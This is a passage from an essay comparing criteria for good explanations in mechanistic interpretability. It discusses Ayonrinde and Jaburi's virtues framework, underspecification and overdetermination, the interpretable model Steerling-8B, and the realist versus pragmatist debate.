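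### Grades for four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade methods according to how much attention they pay to each virtue. The simplest method they consider is clustering, which sorts inputs or internal activity into groups and treats each case like a typical member of its group. The second is sparse autoencoders. The third is circuit analysis, which looks for a small part of the network that corresponds to a simple causal account, so that a change to that part has the effect that one would predict from the account. Compact proofs are the fourth, though they only test explanations and can't produce any. These are some of the grades:

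| | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces causes step by step | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Can turn out to be false | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Appeals to general laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

According to their comments, sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, because researchers can lengthen the list of features without much justification, and some features hardly affect the network's output. Circuit researchers want a circuit to match the network's behaviour, include everything that matters and contain nothing unnecessary, but often can't achieve all three. These researchers also tend to explain one behaviour at a time, even when two behaviours share parts of the network. Compact proofs directly favour accuracy and simplicity. Simplicity here means how little computation the proof needs, which isn't quite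 any of the three measures of simplicity above.

The grades are the researchers' own judgements, based on a published list of criteria. Jaburi also worked on the proofs for the group networks, so the favourable grades for compact proofs are not independent. A grade for a method also doesn't show which of two circuits is the real one.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses a much shorter list of criteria for a good explanation, only faithfulness and complexity, and treats the search for one as a constrained optimisation problem. These criteria are easier to calculate, but they seem to leave out an explanation's success with facts it was not designed to explain, such as the popularity of one of the 4×4 representations.

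### A different kind of pluralism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their framework pluralist, but Zednik or Beisbart and Räz would mean something different by the word. The virtues in the framework are supposed to be several signs that an explanation is true, just as a rash, a fever and a blood test can all be signs of measles. Whether something is a sign of truth doesn't depend on who is asking. By contrast, Zednik's bank teller and regulator need different facts, and Watson and Floridi's score for relevance changes with what Alice could gain from a lawsuit. Someone could accept Ayonrinde and Jaburi's whole framework and still think that interpretability is a single concept.

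The two kinds of pluralism can probably be combined if people separate two decisions. The audience decides which question needs an answer, and the virtues help researchers choose among rival answers. The audience then matters again, because a true answer may be too long for the person who asked.

For example, suppose an engineer wants a five-card network to ignore a shuffle's sign (whether it is odd or even) and needs to know which units to remove. Both of the original accounts include a few units that deal only with the sign, so she doesn't have to choose between them. A researcher who wants to know what the other units do has to choose one account or find a better one, and it would make no sense to pick the one that suits her purposes.

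Ayonrinde and Jaburi blur this distinction in an appendix by saying that researchers can weigh the virtues differently depending on how they want to use an explanation. If a virtue is a sign of truth, the explanation's intended use can't make it a better sign. Their advice is reasonable if it means that some uses allow more error than others. A rough account of a network may be good enough for finding units to remove, but not for proving that the network is accurate.

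### When the virtues do not single out an explanation

Signs that an explanation is true are most useful when they point to the only true one. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well.

*Underspecification* means that the evidence is too thin to decide between explanations. The matrix and coset mechanisms are underspecified when the only evidence is the network's answers. The paper's remedy is to restrict the explanations that researchers may consider, for instance to those with no unnecessary parts, so simplicity helps determine which explanations are considered at all. But the paper also warns that when researchers choose among explanations that fit equally well, they rely on arbitrary preferences that they rarely validate. A preference for simple explanations needs evidence that they tend to be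 right about networks, and a general argument from the history of physics doesn't provide that.

The other reason is *overdetermination*, which means that a network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. If researchers switch off one pathway, another may take over, so the behaviour doesn't change. If two researchers each trace a different pathway, both of their explanations are simple and predict the outputs perfectly. The full explanation includes both pathways and is less simple than either, so a preference for simplicity would lead people away from it. The remedy here is better experiments, such as switching off both pathways at once.

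The conflict over the group networks was eventually resolved, which is encouraging. More detailed study of the weights produced an account that kept the sound observations from both sides. But reaching that account took three papers, for a network with one hidden layer. In other toy networks, exhaustive searches have found many incompatible explanations, even when the weights were random.

Equally accurate networks can also work differently. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with the same design and training data learned different kinds and numbers of representations depending on their random starting weights. Wu and colleagues' 100 networks were all almost perfectly accurate, yet their explanation fitted only 55. The networks in which the direction $a$ varied had larger weights and were less confident in the right answers, so the networks were not equally good in every respect.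 An explanation of one network is therefore weak evidence about how another works, even when both give the same answers. An auditor who approves a bank's model because of how it works would have to examine it again after the bank retrains it.

Developers could also use this variety by training a network to have a mechanism people can follow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Just before the output, a layer divides the model's activity into contributions from labelled concepts, chosen from a library of over 33,000, plus a remainder. People can turn a concept up or down and see what changes. On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

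This makes it more plausible that a model can be interpretable without losing much accuracy, as Rudin had argued. But the exact division into concepts covers only the last step. A conventional network still determines which concepts apply, and the layer doesn't show how. Steerling-8B is a clear improvement for someone who wants to know what contributed to an output, but it doesn't explain much of how the model got from the text to the concepts.

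### Understanding or practical use

Researchers also disagree about what this work is for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. If so, how well a proposed explanation fits the network doesn't depend on whether anyone has a use for the explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the search for the one true algorithm as a form of scientific realism and argues for pragmatism instead. Pragmatists see explanations as models that people build to predict and control a system, and they consider an explanation good if it does this reliably. The paper treats usefulness as something researchers should measure, not as a matter of opinion.

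The two sides differ less in practice than this suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to succeed at practical tasks, because they count that success as evidence of truth. A pragmatist needs explanations that still work when someone changes the network or gives it unfamiliar inputs, and explanations that get the mechanism right are more likely to do so. Both sides would reject the claim that a network with random weights has learned to recognise opinions.

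A pragmatist and a realist could disagree about when to stop investigating a model. Suppose engineers remove a dangerous ability by switching off certain features, and the ability stays gone in every test they can think of. A pragmatist could be satisfied with that, but a realist would still want to know what the features do, and could add that a deeper account might reveal a situation in which the ability comes back. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how likely that is and how bad it would be, and engineers can't learn these things from either philosophy.

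Compact proofs appeal to both sides because they measure understanding by something people can do with it. For the five-card networks, the method saves about a second and a half. It would be far more valuable for a model with too many inputs to test, but in 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.
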